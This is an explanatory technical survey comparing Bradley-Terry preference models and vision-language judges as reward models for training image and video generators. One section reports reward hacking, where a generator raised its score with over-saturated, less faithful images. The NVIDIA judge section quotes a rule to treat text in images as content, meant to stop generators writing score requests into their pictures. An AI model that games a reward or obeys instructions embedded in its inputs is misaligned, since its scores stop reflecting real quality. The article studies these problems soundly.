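# Bradley-Terry preference models and generative vision-language judges as reward models for image and video generation

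## How image and video generators are trained against a score

In image and video generation, a reward model scores a generated image or video against its prompt, as a substitute for human judgement. Developers use the score to pick the best of several outputs and to train the generator through reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the generator produces outputs, receives scores for them and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that scored well.

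Most of this work uses one of two kinds of reward model. A scalar preference model learns from human choices between two images made for the same prompt, and outputs one number per image. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula, published in 1952, to convert the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer one item to the other. A generative judge is a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that also accepts images or video. Its score comes from the words it writes or from the probability it assigns to a word such as "yes".

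### From noise to picture

Most current generators are diffusion models or the closely related flow-matching models. During training, a program mixes real images with random noise, in proportions that run from all image to all noise, and the network learns to predict the direction from one to the other. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines the mixture at time $t$ as $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$, where $x_0$ is the image and $x_1$ the noise, and the network's target is the velocity $x_1 - x_0$. To make a new image, the software starts with pure noise and follows the predicted velocity backwards in small steps. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open model used in much of this research, takes 40 steps by default. The network also receives the prompt as input at every step. Recent video generators use the same framework.

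This training teaches the network to imitate its data, but its outputs can still fail to match the prompt. On GenEval, a benchmark of short prompts such as "a photo of four giraffes", Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium produced the right objects, counts, colours and positions 63% of the time. On prompts that specify where one object is relative to another, its success rate was 24%.

A program can check images made from prompts of this kind. For counting prompts, Liu and colleagues ran an object detector over each picture and set the reward to $1 - |N_{\text{gen}} - N_{\text{ref}}|/N_{\text{ref}}$, where $N_{\text{gen}}$ is the number of objects detected and $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the number requested. A picture with three giraffes instead of four gets 0.75. For prompts that asked for a sign with specific text, they counted the letter edits needed to correct the sign and divided by the length of the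 requested text.

Few real image requests can be checked automatically. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Arena, a company that ranks image models by blind public votes, discusses a prompt for a country road in an Impressionist style. No detector can settle whether the brushwork is convincing. If the picture also contains a woman the prompt never mentioned, she may be a mistake or a legitimate creative choice. A mathematics problem has a known answer to compare against, but image rewards are often unverifiable and imperfect proxies for what people prefer, according to *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026). Training on such requests therefore requires a learned scorer.

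### One training step

*A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces a common form of the procedure to a short loop. The software draws a prompt, and the generator makes a group of images for it, each from different starting noise (Liu and colleagues used groups of 24). The reward model scores every image. The software then converts the scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$ into group-relative advantages:

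$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

An update to the generator's weights makes images with a positive advantage more likely and images with a negative advantage less likely. The loop then repeats with the updated generator.

Suppose four images score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is about 0.22, so their advantages are roughly −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 10.2, 10.4, 10.6 and 10.8 would give the same advantages. The scorer's scale therefore does not affect the advantages, and neither does any fixed bonus for an easy or attractive subject. The generator learns only from differences between images made from the same prompt.

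This also has two drawbacks. If the scorer gives every image in the group the same score, the generator learns nothing from that prompt, even if the score is correct. And scores of 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503 yield those same four advantages, so noise in the scorer can change the generator as much as a real difference in quality.

The loop serves an objective that Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, write as

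$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,c)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot|c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|c)\big)$$

Here $x$ is an image that the generator $p_\theta$ makes for prompt $c$. The first term is the expected reward. The second term penalizes the generator for drifting from a reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the generator before RL. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the generator's output distribution has moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

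In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the penalty preserved image quality with one reward and variety with another. They trained on the GenEval reward with and without the penalty, and both runs reached 0.95. On a separate set of prompts, DeQA, an automatic measure of visible distortion (higher is better), fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty but only to 4.01 with it. When they trained against PickScore, a scalar preference model, leaving the penalty out did no measurable harm to quality, but different starting noise produced nearly identical pictures. They suspect that the quality measures missed any damage because they overlap with PickScore. Training takes longer with the penalty.

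### Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT

Training a flow model to make a given image more likely is difficult because the starting noise fully determines the path to the finished image, and the image's probability takes a lot of computation to calculate. Flow-GRPO (Liu and colleagues) adapts group relative policy optimisation, an algorithm for language models. It adds fresh noise at every denoising step while preserving the original distribution of the mixtures of image and noise at each stage. Each step then becomes a draw from a normal distribution with a known formula. The update compares the step's probability under the new and old weights, multiplies that ratio by the advantage, and clips the ratio to discourage large changes in a single update.

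*Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that every step in generating an image is assigned the same advantage, whether that step improved the image or made it worse. Liu and colleagues also found that reducing the number of denoising steps to 10 during training made training more than four times faster without lowering the final reward.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, avoid the probabilities altogether. They subtract the group's mean from each score, divide by a normalising factor and squeeze the result into a weight $r$ between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for an image at the mean. Then they add noise to the finished image, as in ordinary training, and minimise

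$$r\,\|v^{+} - v\|^2 + (1-r)\,\|v^{-} - v\|^2$$

where $v$ is the correct velocity for that image. In the simplest setting $v^{+}$ is the current network's prediction, and $v^{-}$ is its mirror image on the far side of the old network's prediction. A high-scoring image pulls the network towards itself. A low-scoring one pulls the mirror image, which pushes the network away. The method needs only finished images and their scores, and works with any sampling procedure.

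Zheng and colleagues report that DiffusionNFT raised a model's GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.98 within about 1,000 iterations, while Flow-GRPO took more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. The starting score is low because they switched off classifier-free guidance, a standard sampling aid with which the untrained model scores 0.63. When they dropped the term for low-scoring images, the reward collapsed almost at once, so a scorer's ability to recognise bad images matters as much as its ability to recognise good ones. Su and colleagues used DiffusionNFT to compare reward models, and Ban and colleagues applied it in 2026 to two much stronger generators, FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram-4.

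### Selection without training

A score can also be used without changing the generator. In best-of-N, the software generates N images for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Each image returned therefore takes N times as much compute to generate, and the method can never return an image that the original generator would not have made. This also limits the damage from a flawed scorer, which can only make a bad choice among the generator's ordinary outputs.

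*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) repeats the selection. Its preference model, also named HPSv3, first chooses among four generators and then picks the best image in a batch, which the chosen generator partly re-noises and redraws. The average score rose from 11.59 to 12.84 over four rounds of redrawing and then levelled off. Some rise was to be expected, because HPSv3 both selected the images and scored them. A small study with human evaluators provides stronger evidence. In that study, images selected this way beat images selected by an older model, ImageReward, 87% of the time.

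### Reward hacking

Optimising a generator against an imperfect score leads to reward hacking, in which the score rises but the quality it is meant to measure stays the same or falls. Hong and colleagues trained a small generator, Janus-Pro, against HPS, a preference model that gives higher scores to visually striking images. The HPS score rose, but the pictures drifted towards unrealistic, over-saturated colours, and the objects in them became less faithful to the prompt. The generator learned to produce bright colours because they were associated with pictures people liked.

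### Three choices behind a reward model

Arguments about "preference models" and "VLM judges" often run together three design choices that developers can make separately.

Reward models differ in the network they are built on. Older ones use CLIP or its relative BLIP. CLIP is a pair of encoders that map images and texts to vectors so that matching pairs lie close together. Newer reward models start from a vision-language model (VLM), which is far larger and has already learned to answer questions about pictures.

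Reward models also differ in their training signal. Developers can train them on human choices between two outputs or on ratings of single images, or they can use a VLM without further training. Su and colleagues ask such an untuned VLM whether an image is a good picture of the prompt and use the probability of "Yes" as the reward.

The remaining choice is whether the reward model outputs a number from an added layer, the probability of a word, or a written verdict, which determines the training methods available. *RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses a method that sends gradients from the reward model directly into the generator. This works with a number or a word probability, because both change smoothly as the image changes, but not with a written verdict.

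The form also affects how often images tie. Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs in which only one image had visible structural flaws. UnifiedReward, a VLM that outputs a score directly, gave both images the same score in 92 pairs. A judge that uses a word's probability as its score tied on 149, so even a continuous output can fail to separate images. HPS never tied, but it ranked the unflawed image higher in only 108 pairs, little better than chance, and group-relative training would have passed on its errors at full strength.

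HPSv3 overlaps both camps because it is a scalar preference model built on a VLM. Ma and colleagues identify the VLM as Qwen2-VL-7B, while Su and colleagues give the later Qwen2.5-VL-7B. HPSv3 is trained on human pairwise choices, using a variant of the Bradley-Terry formula that treats each score as a normal distribution with its own uncertainty. Added layers output the score directly, without generating text.

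Wu and colleagues argue that the Bradley-Terry objective fits badly with a network built to predict the next word. Their main model is a pairwise judge, which compares two images and answers "yes" or "no". They still use the Bradley-Terry objective to train their pointwise version, which scores one image alone, by applying it to the probability of "yes".

| Reward model | Network | Training signal | Output |
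|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore, HPSv2 | CLIP | Human pairs | Number from image–text similarity |
| HPSv3 (Ma and colleagues) | VLM | Human pairs | Number from added layers |
| Arena preference model (Ban and colleagues) | VLM | About 5 million human votes on pairs | Number from an added layer |
| RewardDance, pointwise (Wu and colleagues) | VLM | Preference pairs | Probability of "yes" |
| Untrained VLM (Su and colleagues) | VLM | None | Probability of "Yes" |
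| Arena checklist judge (Ban and colleagues) | VLM | None | Share of questions answered "yes" |

PickScore and a checklist judge differ in all three columns, so it is hard to tell from comparing them which difference affected the results. Experiments that vary only one column are more useful but rarer. Ma and colleagues held the training data fixed and swapped the network. Agreement with human choices on their own test set rose from 63.5% with CLIP to 76.9% with the 7-billion-parameter VLM, but a 2-billion-parameter VLM reached only 66.3%, so much of the gain seems to come from size. Su and colleagues varied the output while keeping the VLM and human pairs the same. Using the probability of "Yes" as the score predicted human choices about 2 percentage points less accurately than using an added layer, but preserved more of the VLM's original ability to understand images.

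### Where the approaches part

That trade-off leads to the first of four disputes, which is about prompt faithfulness, or whether a scorer can detect that an image contains what the prompt describes, as described. Su and colleagues find that training on human preferences weakens this ability even in a strong VLM. It is still unclear whether preference training inherently causes this loss or whether better data could prevent it.

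A model of what most people like may give an image a lower score for being flat, plain or ugly, even when the user asked for that. A judge that receives the request as an instruction might do better, provided that it follows the instruction and does not favor a particular style.

People also disagree about the same image. Ma and colleagues put average agreement among annotators at 59.9% in an earlier dataset and 76.5% in their own. Of the pairs their annotators labelled, they trained only on those with agreement above 95%. This gives a cleaner signal but leaves out the cases in which tastes differ. It is disputed whether one score per image can serve people with different tastes, and whether a judge with written criteria avoids the problem or leaves the choice of taste to whoever writes the criteria.

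Researchers also disagree about which kind of scorer holds up better when a generator is trained against it. Wu and colleagues claim that large generative judges resist reward hacking, citing as evidence that the judges' rewards stay varied late in training. Hong and colleagues found distorted, artifact-ridden images under every reward they tried, including a fine-tuned VLM judge.

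## The case for scalar models trained on human choices

When someone compares two images for the same prompt, the comparison shows only which one they picked. A scalar preference model has to learn from many such choices how to score any image, including images that nobody has compared. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula to relate scores to choices.

### The formula and the loss

Give each image a positive strength $s$, and suppose that people pick image 1 over image 2 with probability $s_1/(s_1+s_2)$. An image of strength 3 then beats an image of strength 1 three times in four. A network's output can be negative, so developers set the strength to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the score that the network outputs. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_1}$ gives

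$$P(x_1 \succ x_2 \mid c) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}} = \sigma(r_1-r_2)$$

The left side is the probability that people prefer image $x_1$ to image $x_2$ for prompt $c$. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Scores of 2.0 and 1.0 differ by 1.0, and $1/(1+e^{-1})$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will choose the first image about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 2.0 gives 88% and a gap of 3.0 gives 95%.

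Training adjusts the network so that the choices people actually made become more probable. Su and colleagues give the standard loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)\big]$$

where $r_w$ is the score of the image the person picked, $r_l$ is the score of the other one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person picked the image with the score of 2.0 and 1.31 if they picked the other. The gradient on the gap between the scores equals the probability that the model gave to the choice the person did not make: 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Confident mistakes therefore change the network most.

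Suppose 100 people judge this pair and 73 pick the first image. The average loss is lowest when the gap between the two scores is $\log(73/27)$, or about 1.0. The gap therefore measures how lopsided the vote was, not how strongly the voters felt. The best-fitting gap grows without limit if every voter prefers the same image, however faintly, and is zero if the voters split evenly, even if they feel strongly.

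### What the formula assumes

The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that each image has a single underlying quality for its prompt, which combines everything that matters about the image, from the brushwork to the number of objects. It also assumes that the image's score is the same in every comparison. In practice, how people judge an image can depend on the one beside it. A slightly tilted horizon may go unnoticed beside a cluttered picture but stand out beside one with a level horizon. A network that scores one image at a time cannot represent this effect.

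Single scores also cannot represent cyclic preferences. Suppose image A has richer colour than B, B has cleaner faces than C, and C has the right number of boats while A does not. Viewers who respond to the most obvious difference could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but no three scores can reproduce those preferences. The Bradley-Terry formula also determines the strength of the third preference from the other two. Suppose instead that A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time. Both score gaps are 1.0, so the gap between A and C is 2.0, and the model predicts that A beats C 88% of the time. If the true rate is 75%, some error remains however much data the developers collect.

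The two probabilities add up to 1, so none is left for "I have no preference". Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), who introduced PickScore in *Pick-a-Pic*, let people mark ties and counted each tie in training as half a vote for each image.

### Why scores do not compare across prompts

Add any number $b(c)$ that depends only on the prompt to every score for that prompt. Both images in a pair gain the same amount, so the gap, the predicted probability and the loss all stay the same:

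$$\big(r(x_1,c)+b(c)\big) - \big(r(x_2,c)+b(c)\big) = r(x_1,c) - r(x_2,c)$$

One model might score two pictures of giraffes at 2.0 and 1.0 and two pictures of a country road at 7.0 and 6.0, while another scores both pairs at 2.0 and 1.0. Both models fit the votes equally well because the gap within each pair is the same. The votes therefore don't show whether the worse road picture is better than the better giraffe picture. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* that a score of 0.8 has no stable meaning across prompts, sets of candidates or checkpoints of the same model.

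Group-relative training and best-of-N both compare images within one prompt, so the shift does not affect them. It matters when people treat the scores as absolute measures of quality. Ma and colleagues used HPSv3 to score 11 generators on 1,000 prompts in each of 12 categories. Kolors averaged 11.79 on characters and 9.87 on design. Kolors may draw characters better, or character prompts may just have a larger shift. Comparing generators within a category is sound because they all received the same prompts, so the shifts cancel. On science prompts, Kolors averaged 11.06 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 7.61, so HPSv3 does rank Kolors higher there. A service that hid every image scoring below a fixed threshold would be stricter on some prompts than on others merely because of the shift.

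### Who chose, and what they were told

The loss works with any comparisons, including ones that no human made. Li and colleagues trained a small added layer on a frozen VLM to score a web caption above a copy with one fact changed, such as a red fence turned blue. Two versions trained on different kinds of edit reached similar accuracy on a standard benchmark, but differed by 6.4 percentage points at spotting captions that described things absent from the image. What a score measures therefore depends on the comparisons used in training and, for models trained on people's choices, on who chose and what instructions they had.

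Three papers from 2023 established the pattern for images: *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues), the PickScore paper (Kirstain and colleagues), and *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues), which introduced HPSv2. HPSv3 followed in 2025 and Arena's preference model in 2026.

| Model | Network | Human comparisons | Who chose, and on what basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward (Xu and colleagues) | BLIP | 136,892, including test pairs | Trained annotators, who rated match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked by preference |
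| PickScore (Kirstain and colleagues) | CLIP-H | 583,747 for training | Users of an app, who picked the image they preferred for their own prompt |
| HPSv2 (Wu and colleagues) | CLIP ViT-H/14 | 645,090 for training | Contractors, who ranked by aesthetic appeal and weighed match to the prompt against image quality |
| HPSv3 (Ma and colleagues) | Qwen2-VL-7B | 1.17 million in the dataset | Screened annotators, who judged aesthetics, similarity to the prompt and coherence, plus users of the Midjourney generator |
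| Arena preference model (Ban and colleagues) | Qwen3.6-27B | About 5 million | Public voters in blind comparisons |

For ImageReward, annotators ranked four to nine images per prompt. Ranking collects pairs efficiently, since an order of nine images contains 36 comparisons. The prompts came from DiffusionDB, a public collection of real users' prompts. Xu and colleagues gave the annotators written guidance on how to settle conflicts between the criteria. Harmlessness was one criterion, so a low score can reflect offensive content as well as a poor picture. The network overfitted quickly, and Xu and colleagues had to freeze some of its layers to get good results.

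Kirstain and colleagues set no criteria for choosing between images. Users of their app wrote a prompt, saw two images, and picked one or declared a tie. The app replaced each rejected image with a new one until the user moved on to another prompt. Each comparison therefore records the judgement of the person who wanted the picture. The training data came from 4,375 users, but a few prompts with many comparisons can dominate such data, so Kirstain and colleagues gave each comparison less weight the more often its prompt appeared.

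HPSv2 returned to paid staff, with 50 labellers and 7 quality checkers who had no special training in art. They were instructed to rank images by "universal and personal aesthetic appeal". The training set combined real photographs with images from four generators, whereas earlier datasets consisted mainly of images from Stable Diffusion and its variants. Wu and colleagues also had ChatGPT rewrite the DiffusionDB prompts, because many of them listed contradictory styles or relied on a few names. About 15% of the originals mentioned one artist, Greg Rutkowski. The rewriting made the prompts easier to understand, but it sometimes removed the requested style. A prompt for the goddess Isis as a "renaissance oil painting" became a plain sentence about a regal depiction of Isis, so a scorer cannot learn from comparisons for that sentence whether an image is a good Renaissance oil painting.

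Ma and colleagues screened annotators more strictly. Twenty professional artists first labelled 600 pairs, and annotators had to match those labels on at least 16 of 20 pairs before starting work. Between 9 and 19 people then judged each pair. The dataset also contains 57,759 high-quality photographs, which set a standard above what the generators could reach, and 331,955 Midjourney images with the choices that users made on Discord. The paper reports 1.17 million comparisons in the dataset but 1.5 million in its description of the training run.

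In HPSv3's variant of the formula, the network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a spread for each image, and the prediction is the Bradley-Terry probability averaged over the two normal distributions. A wide spread pulls the prediction towards 50%. With means of 2.0 and 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1 for each image, the prediction falls from 73% to about 68%. The model can therefore make a less confident prediction without moving the two means closer together. The benefit was small, far smaller than that of replacing CLIP with a large VLM. With the same network, adding the spread raised accuracy from 76.3% to 76.9% on the HPSv3 test set and from 70.6% to 72.8% on the PickScore test set, where the gain was largest.

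Arena's model uses the plain formula. Ban and colleagues added one linear layer to Qwen3.6-27B, a VLM about four times the size of the one in HPSv3. The layer reads the network's internal state at a marker placed after the image and outputs the score. The votes date from April 2025 to June 2026 and cover images from more than 100 generators. The team removed careless voters and low-quality prompts, then trained on each remaining vote once. They also slightly shifted the brightness, contrast and colour of every training image and added faint noise, so the score would depend less on low-level pixel properties.

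### How much the number of votes matters

Arena's main argument for collecting so many votes is a scaling experiment. Ban and colleagues saved their preference model at several points during its training and used each version to train the generator FLUX.2-dev. Gemini-3.5-flash, acting as judge, then compared the trained generator with the original on 1,000 prompts. The win rate is the share of comparisons the trained generator won.

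| Human comparisons seen | Approximate training updates | Win rate over the original generator |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.537 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.607 |
| 500,000 | 500 | 0.611 |
| About 5.6 million | 5,400 | 0.642 |

The middle column is calculated from the batch size of about 1,000 pairs per update. The version with 10,000 comparisons is the full model stopped after about ten updates. A model trained repeatedly on those 10,000 comparisons might do better, so the experiment mixes the effect of more comparisons with the effect of more training. The change in win rate between 100,000 and 500,000 comparisons is too small to interpret, because a win rate measured on 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. The rise from 0.537 to 0.642 is much larger than that error, but each figure comes from a single run.

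In all of these runs, the reward also included checklists of yes/no questions about the prompt, which a generative judge answered. With the full preference model as the only reward, the win rate was 0.507, close to no improvement. The experiment therefore suggests that training a preference model on more votes makes it more useful when combined with a checklist.

In the same recipe, PickScore had a lower win rate than Arena's model when Gemini judged the images (0.581 against 0.642) but a higher one when GPT-5.4 did (0.611 against 0.561). PickScore is three years older, has a much smaller network and was trained on about a tenth of the data. If the larger model's advantage depends on which VLM judges the images, that is a further reason to treat these win rates as weak evidence of what people would prefer.

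### The advocates' argument

Supporters of scalar preference models point first to the training data, which records which of two images people chose. Kirstain and colleagues add that the best people to ask are those who wanted the image, because a prompt captures only part of what a user has in mind and a paid annotator sees only the prompt. They tested this by asking friends and colleagues to guess the choices of the app's users. The guessers scored 68.0%, with half credit when only one side called a tie, compared with 70.5% for PickScore and 56.8% for random guessing. Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's result superhuman, but they acknowledge that the guessers did not know what the users had wanted, so the result is stronger evidence for the value of asking users than for any special skill in the network.

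A model trained on many people's choices can also predict choices better than any one of those people can. In the HPSv2 test set, one annotator agreed with another on 78.1% of pairs, while HPSv2 agreed with the annotators on 83.3%. Wu and colleagues explain that such a model can learn the annotators' average preference. This works when annotators disagree because of lapses and chance, but if their tastes differ, the average may suit none of them.

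General knowledge of pictures does not seem to be enough to predict these choices. Su and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which they identify as the network beneath HPSv3, on the ImageReward test pairs. Before any preference training, ranking the images by the model's probability of answering "Yes" matched the human choice 56.6% of the time, slightly above chance. HPSv3 matched it 66.8% of the time. The untrained VLM was given a simple question, and better instructions might narrow the gap.

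Advocates also value a continuous score because it rises slightly when an image improves slightly, whereas a checklist of ten questions has only eleven possible results. A smooth score can also train a generator directly, as in RewardDance. In Xu and colleagues' Reward Feedback Learning, the generator runs at least 30 of its 40 denoising steps, predicts the finished image, and receives the gradient of the ImageReward score on that prediction. They chose the late steps because ImageReward gave uniformly low scores to images predicted during the first 15, and its scores separated good results from bad only after about step 30. A judge that outputs the probability of "yes" shares the advantage of a continuous score.

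Scalar models' saving in compute is easiest to see in RL, where the reward model has to score every image the generator makes. Ban and colleagues generated 1,152 images in each of 150 rounds, or 172,800 in all, in groups of 24. A scalar model needs one forward pass per image, or 24 per group. A pairwise judge that compared every image in the group with every other would face 276 pairs, or 552 if it saw each pair in both orders to cancel any bias towards the first image, and it might also have to write out its reasoning for each comparison. Li and colleagues make the same point about their own scorer, which needs one pass per response, while the judge has to generate text in both orders. They also report that the judge was more accurate, by 4.7 points on one benchmark. A pointwise judge that only outputs the probability of "yes" also needs just one pass, so scalar models save passes only when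 compared with judges that generate text or compare images. The size of the network matters too, since one pass through Arena's 27-billion-parameter model takes far more compute than one through CLIP.

Finally, people can often say which of two pictures they like better without being able to say why. A list of criteria can include only what its writer could put into words, but a model trained on choices doesn't need a list. If voters respond to the balance of a composition or the softness of the light, that response is in the data even if no one has named it.

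Kirstain and colleagues give an example of human choices revealing something that a designed measure missed. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), long the standard measure of image generators, compares the overall statistics of generated images with those of real photographs and ignores the prompts. Raising the guidance setting, which makes a generator follow its prompt more closely, often worsens FID, but people usually find the results more pleasing. When they compared nine models on 100 captions, PickScore's ranking had a correlation of 0.917 with human preferences, while FID's had a correlation of −0.900, which means it ranked the models almost backwards. PickScore acquired its preference for strong guidance from the human choices it was trained on, without anyone specifying it. However, FID is a weak baseline, and beating it does not show that a capable VLM with well-written criteria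 would miss the same preference.

Learning from choices without reasons also has a drawback. Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Arena-T2I Hard*, an earlier paper from Arena, object that Bradley-Terry scorers follow broad preferences but mix visual appeal with obedience to the prompt. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore sometimes chose the more attractive image over the more faithful one. If a prompt asks for four giraffes and a voter picks an image of three in golden light over one of four under a grey sky, the dataset records the choice but not whether the voter noticed that a giraffe was missing.

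## The case for vision-language models as judges

Developers can ask a generative judge direct questions about an image, such as how many giraffes it contains. They give a vision-language model the image, the prompt and an instruction, then convert its response into a reward. The reward can come from a score the judge writes or from the probability it assigns to "yes". The judge can also choose between two images, and it can write out its reasoning before answering.

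### A written score

NVIDIA used written scores to train a 30-billion-parameter image generator, and *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) includes the judge's full instructions. The generator builds images from discrete tokens instead of removing noise, but its training uses the same group-relative advantages. The judge scores each image separately, writing whole numbers from 0 to 10, where 0 means complete failure, 6 a normal pass, and 9 or 10 exceptional accuracy. Six of the scores concern alignment with the prompt, and the judge writes "N/A" for any that cover something the prompt doesn't require.

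| Alignment field | Weight | Cap on total alignment if this field scores 3 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects and count | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Attributes, such as colour | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Layout and relations | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Actions and pose | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Scene and style | 0.10 | None |
| Text in the image | 0.25 | 0.50 |

A seventh score covers technical quality, such as sharpness, noise and obvious defects. The judge is told to ignore beauty in both parts, so the reward deliberately leaves out much of what a preference model measures. The judge is also told to treat any text in the image as content and never as an instruction. Without that rule, a generator might learn to write requests for a high score into its pictures.

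Software divides the scores by 10, averages the applicable alignment fields by weight, applies the caps and computes

$$R = 0.7\,\bar r_{\text{align}} + 0.3\,\bar r_{\text{quality}}$$

One of NVIDIA's prompts specifies six flowers in front of an umbrella. Suppose an image shows four flowers, and the judge gives it 3 for count, 9 for layout and 9 for quality. The weighted alignment average is 0.48, but the low count score caps it at 0.35. The cap lowers the reward from 0.606 to 0.515, so the high layout score compensates less for the missing flowers.

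Whole-number scores often tie, and small differences between them may be noise. NVIDIA's software generates 32 images per prompt and discards the group unless the highest and lowest alignment scores are at least 2 points apart on the ten-point scale. It keeps drawing prompts until 48 groups pass. As the generator improved, fewer groups passed, and the team switched to harder prompts. The filter keeps uninformative groups out of training, but for every rejected group, 32 images are generated and judged without being used.

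The judge also writes a short reason for its scores. In NVIDIA's template, the reason comes after the alignment scores. Because a VLM generates text in order, the reason cannot have influenced those scores unless the judge reasoned before starting the template.

### The probability of a word

Before writing each word, a VLM computes a number called a logit for every word in its vocabulary, and converts the logits into probabilities. Developers can ask whether an image matches its prompt and use the probability of "yes" as the reward. If only "yes" and "no" are allowed, that probability is

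$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{e^{f_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{f_{\text{yes}}}+e^{f_{\text{no}}}} = \sigma(f_{\text{yes}}-f_{\text{no}})$$

where $f$ is a word's logit. This is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula, but here it compares two answers about one image, not the scores of two images. Two images that would both get a written "yes" can now get 0.71 and 0.94.

The same method makes numerical scores finer. Suppose a judge gives a probability of 0.3 to a score of 3, 0.6 to a 4 and 0.1 to a 5. Its most likely written answer is 4, but its expected score, the average weighted by probability, is 3.8. If the probabilities for another image are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the most likely answer is still 4, but the expected score is 4.2.

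*Test-Time Reasoning Through Visual Human Preferences with VLMs and Soft Rewards* (Gambashidze, Sobolev and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this helps. Qwen2.5-VL-7B reasoned about images from the ImageReward test set and then scored them. Before RL, its written scores matched human choices 51.0% of the time, about the rate of guessing, while its expected scores matched them 55.4% of the time. After RL on ImageReward's training data, the figures were 59.2% and 64.9%. The model's probabilities therefore contained information that was missing from its written scores.

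### Comparing two images: RewardDance

A judge can also compare two images for the same prompt and choose the better one. To avoid comparing every pair in a group, Gambashidze, Sobolev and colleagues pick one image at random as an anchor, give it a score of 0.5 and compare the other images only with it. A group of 24 then needs 23 comparisons instead of 276.

RewardDance, ByteDance's reward model, also compares each new image with a reference. The instruction lists criteria such as object consistency, text accuracy and style, and asks whether image 2 is better than image 1. The reward is

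$$r(x_1,x_2,c,i) = P(\text{yes} \mid x_1,x_2,c,i)$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the images, $c$ is the prompt and $i$ the instruction.

Wu and colleagues prefer using the probability of "yes", which comes from the VLM's existing output, to adding an output layer. An added layer makes a network built for next-word prediction produce a new kind of output. They argue that this mismatch keeps the reward model from using all of its existing knowledge and from benefiting fully from greater size.

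They tested the argument by training two generators against different 8-billion-parameter reward models. Human evaluators then scored the images out of 100 on whether they showed the key elements of 240 prompts. Before RL, FLUX.1-dev scored 67.0 and ByteDance's Seedream 3.0 scored 74.1.

| Reward model | FLUX.1-dev | Seedream 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer, one image | 70.8 | 80.7 |
| Probability of "yes", one image | 71.6 | 81.0 |
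| Probability of "yes", with a reference image | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| The same, also trained on written reasons | Not reported | 83.6 |

Replacing the output layer had the smallest effect. It added 0.3 points on Seedream, less than full marks on one extra prompt would add. Adding a reference helped more, and training on written reasons helped most. Wu and colleagues also count instructions as part of the added context, but they did not test instructions separately.

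The reasons in RewardDance's training examples came from a larger ByteDance model, SEED-VL 1.5, and appeared before the verdict in some examples and after it in others. During RL, RewardDance outputs its verdict first to save time, and the reward is the probability of that first word. Any benefit from the reasons must therefore come from having trained RewardDance on them.

The choice of reference images also affects the score. For each prompt, the generator makes up to 16 images before RL, and RewardDance compares them to find the best. Seedream scored 83.6 with the best two of 16 as references, 82.7 with two unselected images, and 80.6 with the worst two. This is probably because weak references are too easy to beat. The slope of the logistic function at probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at 0.5 but only 0.01 at 0.99, so an almost certain "yes" gives the generator little gradient.

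Wu and colleagues then varied the reward model's size. For each size, they measured the model's accuracy on held-out pairs from its own training data and on pairs from public datasets, and trained both generators against it.

| Parameters | Accuracy, own data | Accuracy, public data | FLUX.1-dev | Seedream 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 64.7% | 69.1% | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| 2 billion | 69.4% | 69.6% | 72.4 | 75.3 |
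| 4 billion | 65.4% | 71.9% | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| 8 billion | 74.9% | 71.9% | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26 billion | 78.4% | 80.9% | 73.6 | 84.8 |

Larger reward models generally produced better generators, and the effect was much stronger for Seedream. In text-to-video, the net win rate against the pre-RL generator also rose, from 28% with the smallest reward model to 49% with the largest. Accuracy on the reward model's own data did not reliably predict generator quality, since the 4-billion-parameter version was less accurate than the 2-billion one but trained a much better Seedream. Wu and colleagues think accuracy on unfamiliar data is a better predictor, but it was the same at 4 and 8 billion parameters, while Seedream gained 2.1 points.

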